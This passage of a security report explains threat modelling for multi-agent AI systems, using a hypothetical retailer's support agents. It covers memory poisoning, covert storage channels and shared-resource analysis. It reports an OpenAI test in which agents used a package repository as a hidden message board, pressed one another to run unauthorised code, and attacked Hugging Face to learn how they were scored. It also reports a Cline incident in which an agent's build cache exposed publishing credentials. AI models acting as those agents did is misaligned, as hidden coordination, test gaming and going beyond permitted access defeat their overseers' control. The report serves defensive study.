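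Protecting privacy can make the problem worse. In another example from Ko and colleagues, a patient sends encrypted scans to a diagnosis service whose agents belong to several cloud companies. The agents work on the encrypted data and return an encrypted prescription that only the patient can read. The patient decrypts it, raises the dose and takes the altered prescription to a pharmacy. The companies cannot confirm the original dose because they never saw it. Cryptographic proofs could in principle make the dose verifiable, but Ko and colleagues consider them too slow for practical use.

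These are hypothetical cases in a position paper, which also calls for a halt to large-scale deployment across organisations until such problems are solved. The evidence for such a halt is limited. Unit 42's demonstration over A2A showed a remote agent misleading another organisation's assistant. But in the audit by Yang, Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 44 evaluations kept the same agents throughout, and the other two let agents start new ones under a single administrator. None tested how trust between independently run agents changes as they join and leave, so the frequency and severity of such attacks are unknown.

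The retailer can still protect itself without seeing the whole path. It can treat the maker's agent like any web page and check a reported recall against an official register before paying. This does not work for facts that only the maker knows, such as whether it has privately agreed to replace a faulty batch.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Gap in that evidence |
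|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels that survive rewriting | Fides and SPA with one agent, and multi-CaMeL with a tree of agents, stopped all or nearly all benchmark attacks | No agents rewrote one another's notes in a shared store |
| Checks at the point of effect | Fides and SPA checked labels before each tool call in the same experiments | The checks judged each call separately, not the total effect of many permitted calls |
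| Threat models organised by path | ATAG's graphs contained every step of two known attacks | The attack scenarios had shaped ATAG's rules, and nobody compared the results with those of a layer-based model |
| Contracts and shared logs between organisations | Ko and colleagues propose ways to measure them | No test |

Labels and checks at the point of effect have to be used together, because the payment program cannot refuse a request based on its origin unless the label reaches it. The benchmark results support the combination, although it reduces the number of completed tasks, as reported earlier. PRISM, a newer defence in the survey, addresses one form of cumulative harm by tracking how much of a secret has leaked over several stages and intervening before the whole secret is revealed. It would not catch the forty kettle refunds, because each refund is complete in itself.

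The case for organising a threat model by path rests more on argument than on experiment. Yang, Xu and colleagues describe each attack by the attacker's starting position, the points where its influence passes between agents, and the resulting harm. They then ask five questions about any defence. For the false refund rule, the retailer's answers might be:

| Question | Answer for the support system |
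|---|---|
| Which path should the defence break? | From a stranger's email, through a note by the orchestrator, to a later refund |
| What can it observe? | The agent software knows which emails were in the orchestrator's context window |
| Where and when can it intervene? | Before the store accepts a policy note, and again before payment |
| What must stay trustworthy? | The software that records sources, the sales records and the administrators |
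| What happens if it fails? | Quarantine the note and everything derived from it, then review the refunds it influenced |

An entry such as "memory poisoning: check writes to the store" covers only part of the third row. The question about recovery is especially useful to add, because a team that assigns a threat to a preventive control may never plan for that control to fail. The survey finds that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention.

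The survey also warns that "local protection does not imply path closure". Blocking one step is not enough if the attacker can reach the same result another way, and the number of ways grows quickly as agents are added. In the original support system, any agent can pass a note to any other through the store, so a claim can travel from the intake agent to the refund agent by 16 routes that visit no agent twice. With ten agents there would be 109,601 such routes, too many for a team to review one by one.

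A team can avoid listing every path by finding a point that all of them must cross, as Matsuoka does with his sets of events to prevent. All 16 routes end at the refund agent, so the payment program covers them all. Paths are then most useful for choosing where to put the checks and testing whether an attacker can bypass them. Layers are still convenient for dividing the work afterwards, because different people maintain the mail filter and the database.

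When agents belong to different organisations, the retailer could start with a contract that makes the kettle maker repay refunds based on its agent's false reports. The cost would then fall on the party best placed to prevent those reports. Chu points out that, currently, the company that would pay for better logging is often not the one that suffers without it. To enforce the contract, the retailer would need proof of what the maker's agent said. A digital signature is well suited to this because the maker could not later deny sending the message.

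A shared log would help find the cause. Chu's proposed log format records each step an agent takes and cryptographic hashes of the notes it read and the tool outputs it used. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, so two companies could confirm that they hold the same message without sharing the rest of their files. The retailer could then ask the maker which complaint led to a particular answer. Chu has not tested the format, and it depends on each company logging honestly and keeping the records long enough.

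Ko and colleagues would measure such logs by the share of events that someone can trace from source to result, and they mention 0.9 as a possible threshold below which the system should stop. If two companies could each trace 90% of their own part of the events, and their gaps were independent, they could trace only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% from end to end. To reach 90% together, each would need to trace about 95%. Chu cites a finding that every agent framework in one benchmark lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct causes. His bibliography and text list different authors for that work, so the figure needs checking. If it is roughly right, two companies using such frameworks could, by the same calculation, reconstruct at most about half of the events that pass between them.

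## What do threat models leave out, and how can that be found?

Any resource that one agent can change and another can read may carry information between them, whatever its official purpose. If both can change it, it can serve as shared memory. A folder of temporary files, a software cache or a comment field in a database could all do this, but the data-flow diagram may show none of them. Designers usually log the routes on their diagram, so the logs may not help trace an attack that took another route.

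### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the original statement of this difficulty. He asked how a customer could run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that the program passed nothing to anyone else. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels: the program writes somewhere that an outsider can read, immediately or later.
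- Legitimate channels: the program hides information in output that it has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service.
- Covert channels: the program uses something that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed.

The channels through which Lampson wanted to stop data from leaking can also carry false claims to agents. Storage channels matter most for this, because a model can read a stored sentence without code to interpret it.

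The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, in which it may not call any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. His more workable rule, transitivity, is that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Agents with a shared store violate this condition because they are designed to keep such memory.

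Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel is impractical, he suggested limiting how much it can carry. For example, a bill with a fixed format has room to leak only a few bits or tens of bits. The fixed fields in the intake agent's summary limit what it can carry in the same way.

### A package repository at OpenAI

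In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The test relied on keeping the agents off the internet and preventing agents on separate tasks from communicating. Both kinds of isolation failed at the package repository, an internal server that supplied software to all the agents.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test was scored.

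The design included the repository but did not account for its use as a message board. OpenAI's technical report lists the risks that the environment's controls addressed: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what agents did on the network. Communication between agents is not on the list. METR understands that the repository's developers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI should have confined the repository as well as the agents.

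Agents had already left each other notes in the repository in May, using credentials OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability. An internal team noticed the notes in late May, and responders to a security alert noticed them on 27 June. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the messages. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that response did not know how significant the message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. If someone had added "agents can exchange messages through the repository" to the threat model in May, the team could have checked the July rebuild against it.

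None of the five classes of attacker listed for the support system fits this case, because the agents were trying to pass their tests and no outsider was steering them. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. They also influenced one another. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The retailer should therefore list its own agents as possible attackers, even if nobody has deceived them.

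The exact counts may be inaccurate because the three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had an incomplete record of the messages, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The models also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Lee and Lee (2026) reply in *Subjects, Not Authors* that such controls only make these compromises less frequent. They think the limits that held were the ones OpenAI could enforce, regardless of what it had intended.

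### A build cache at Cline

A more ordinary case involved Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025 the company started using an AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could submit to its public code repository. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the agent could run commands, read the code and edit bug reports, but could not change the code.

Cline overlooked the build cache, which stores files so that software doesn't have to repeat work. The workflow that ran the agent shared this cache with the nightly release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Someone who took control of the agent through a bug report could therefore use the cache to reach the release process. On GitHub, any workflow in a repository can access the cache, even if it doesn't explicitly use caching, so a reviewer could have read the agent's whole configuration without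 finding any mention of the cache.

On 17 February 2026, someone used an exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version also installed OpenClaw, which users had not asked for, and was available for about eight hours. Rizwan says an attacker could have used the cache route, but does not trace how this person obtained the credential.

A security researcher had reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February. It then deleted the wrong credential. The management page showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. Instead of relying on that page, Cline now tests that an old credential has stopped working. It has also removed the bug-sorting agent and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

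### Listing what agents share

Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, a 1983 paper, offers a systematic way to look for such channels. The team makes a table with a row for each property of a shared resource and a column for each operation in the system. It marks a cell R if the operation reads the property and M if it modifies it. A storage channel needs four things:

1. The sender and the receiver can both access the same property.
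2. The sender can make it change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two have some way to start communicating and to keep the signals in order.

The table shows the first three, but the team has to imagine the fourth. With language models, the team should assume the fourth is available, because a written note can include its own explanation. The agents at OpenAI worked out their own conventions for requests, answers and assignments.

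For the support system, giving each agent a column is easier. Suppose the retailer has removed the intake and research agents' write access to the store, and then finds three shared resources missing from its diagram.

| Resource | Intake | Research | Orchestrator | Refund | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store (on the diagram) | R | R | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Folder of attachments and downloads | R, M | R, M | – | R | R |
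| Comment field on each order | M | – | R | – | R |
| Monthly budget for model calls | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M |

The folder undoes much of the earlier fix. If the intake agent saves receipts there and the refund agent opens them, text from a stranger's email can again reach the refund agent without passing through the orchestrator.

The table also shows indirect links. The research agent cannot read the comment field directly, but the orchestrator reads it and writes notes that the research agent reads. Kemmerer's method therefore adds an R for the research agent in the comment row, and repeats this step until the table stops changing.

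Kemmerer advises estimating how much information a channel can carry before deciding whether to block it, add noise to it or ignore it. The retailer can probably ignore the budget as a channel, because agents could signal through it only by making calls and noticing when the money runs out. Capacity is a poor guide for other channels, since a single bit can be enough to get a refund approved.

A team using this method may still miss some channels. Kemmerer warns that a written description of a system cannot reveal them all, so the team should repeat the exercise on the finished code. It may also help to check the platform's documentation, because in the Cline case the agent's access to the cache came from GitHub's own rules.

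### Comparing the diagram with the logs

The log that traces a disputed refund back to a note also shows which agents read one another's notes. After the repair, the log should show at most 12 writer-reader pairs for the store, and the writer in each should be the orchestrator, the refund agent or the reviewer. If the intake agent appears as a writer, the repair has failed. If an expected pair never appears, either the agents don't use that route or the log doesn't cover it.

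Comparing only the arrows on the diagram would have missed the problem at OpenAI, because every agent was supposed to contact the package repository. The sign of trouble was one agent reading what another had written there. The comparison must therefore include the type of operation and the specific entry, as well as the two ends of the connection.

### Following a marked note

Logs also omit any place nobody thought to log. To find such places, a team can plant a harmless marked note in a copy of the system, run ordinary cases, and search for the mark in every context window, message, file and reply. Cisco's harmless test instruction in Claude Code's memory worked similarly.

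A random code is easy to search for, but a summary may drop it. An odd, harmless fact, such as "the Norvik kettle comes with a green cord", is more likely to survive rewording. The retailer could put both in a note about an invented product, then practise its clean-up by trying to remove the note and everything derived from it.

One clean run proves little. If a hidden route carries the mark in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is

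(1 − p)ⁿ

If a route works 5% of the time, the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mark at least once.

Ordinary cases may also fail to trigger the behaviour. Among ExploitGym's 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The retailer should therefore include some cases that its agents cannot complete, such as a refund for an order that does not exist, and watch where the agents look for help.

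### Tests that span several sessions

In his survey of work up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that evaluated attacks across sessions, or slower ones such as gradual drift. He also found little research on such attacks in the coordination, ecosystem or governance layers, with only 9 of his 144 classifications placing them there. His search mostly excluded conference talks by security practitioners and reports from suppliers, so companies may have tested more than he found.

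*MemoryDojo*, which followed poisoned text through a series of later tasks, covers part of this gap, but only for single agents. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes systems with several agents. Its benchmark has 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications, among them an email assistant, a trading system and an online shop.

GreyZone evaluates the automated services that companies use to attack their own agents. When such a service finds no violation, the agent may have resisted, or the service may never have reached the weak point. A separate program therefore checks what happened in each scenario. In the online shop scenario, the attacker is a seller who posts a product review, and the program looks for a customer's real data in outgoing email.

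Another scenario resembles an attack on shared memory. An agent learns a client's contract details in a private conversation with an administrator, and an attacker in a group chat then tries to make the agent repeat them.

GreyZone restores the application's saved data between runs, so that one attack cannot affect the next. This makes the results comparable, but it erases whatever an attack left behind. A single scenario would have to include the later sessions to measure a delayed effect. Zhou and colleagues report only two preliminary case studies, both with the same attack service, so the benchmark does not yet show how well attack services find such flaws.

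The retailer can run its own version of this test without waiting for a benchmark. It could email in a false refund rule, process several weeks' worth of ordinary cases without resetting the memory store, and then request a refund that only the false rule would allow.

### When to repeat the analysis

A threat model describes the system as it was when the team made the model. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a security gap. It recommends using AI agents to attack the system continuously and check that its main security guarantees still hold.

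The team should also repeat its own analysis whenever an agent gains a tool, a store, a credential or a new source of text. Cline's cache became dangerous when the company added an agent that read strangers' bug reports, although nobody had changed the cache. A new model is also a reason to repeat the analysis. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained while agents were already using the repository to communicate.

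Reclassifying data can change what a policy allows, and comparing the old and new policies can miss this. Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement between organisations. Six of them changed only the classification of a field and left the policy's text alone. All six changed what the policy authorised, but a program that compared the old and new policies let them through. In the support system, relabelling a case note as an approved product note would similarly make it start to appear in other customers' cases, even though the search rules had stayed the same.

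Teams also need to know what assumptions their threat model rests on. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) observe in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that these assumptions stay implicit in practice. Lee and Lee set a better example by stating that their design does not address two of the eight threats they list: harmful combinations of permitted actions, and an agent passing data to another agent that should not have it. They also report a limit of their filter, which kept protected fields from the model in all 105 test cases but exposed sensitive values outside the named fields in a further seven cases.

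An assumption is most useful when the team writes it in a form that someone can test.

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The intake agent cannot leave text where the refund agent will read it | Save a marked text everywhere the intake agent can write, then search the refund agent's context windows |
| Policy searches return only the retailer's own rules | Plant a case note worded like a rule, then search for it |
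| A credential works for one case only | Try to use it after the case has closed |

### How complete threat models are

Researchers judge a list of threats by two measures:

precision = valid threats on the list / all threats on the list

recall = valid threats on the list / all valid threats to the system

If a team lists 20 threats, 15 of them valid, and the system faces 50, the list has 75% precision and 30% recall. Low precision wastes the team's time, and low recall leaves some attacks without a control.

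Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students apply STRIDE in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. They counted valid threats per hour and checked how correct the results were. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) lists precision and recall among the measures in that study. Students are a limited guide to professional teams. Recall also depends on someone's list of all valid threats, and if that person overlooks a channel too, missing it does not lower anyone's score.

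The method a team follows can affect which threats it finds. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who assessed it last, and discussed the feasibility of attacks in more detail. Those who assessed risk last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. Both groups found high-priority threats at the same rate, so the extra time may explain much of the difference.

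The retailer can estimate its own recall by having two teams work separately. If they find a and b valid threats, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

If one team finds 20 threats, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different threats between them, so about five remain. The formula assumes that the teams' findings are independent. If both teams start from the same diagram, they will tend to miss the same threats, and the estimate will be too low. One team could start from the logs and the platform's documentation instead.

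A language model could act as one of the teams, but a long list of threats is not evidence of high recall. Nguyen and colleagues' final list was far shorter than the one their model produced. To test a model fairly, researchers could give it the design of a system whose later incidents are missing from its training data. The OpenAI and Cline cases will become less suitable as newer models train on accounts of them.

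Finding more threats doesn't necessarily lead to fewer incidents, and neither Scandariato and colleagues' count of valid threats nor Tuma and colleagues' comparison measures the effect on incidents. Measuring it would take a large experiment. If 10% of systems have a serious incident each year and threat modelling halves that rate, researchers would need about 430 systems in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need to assign systems to the groups at random, because careful companies might do more threat modelling and also have fewer incidents for other reasons.

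A company can check after every incident or near miss whether its threat model already included the attack route. The share of routes included gives a rough estimate of the threat model's recall, but only for attacks that somebody noticed.
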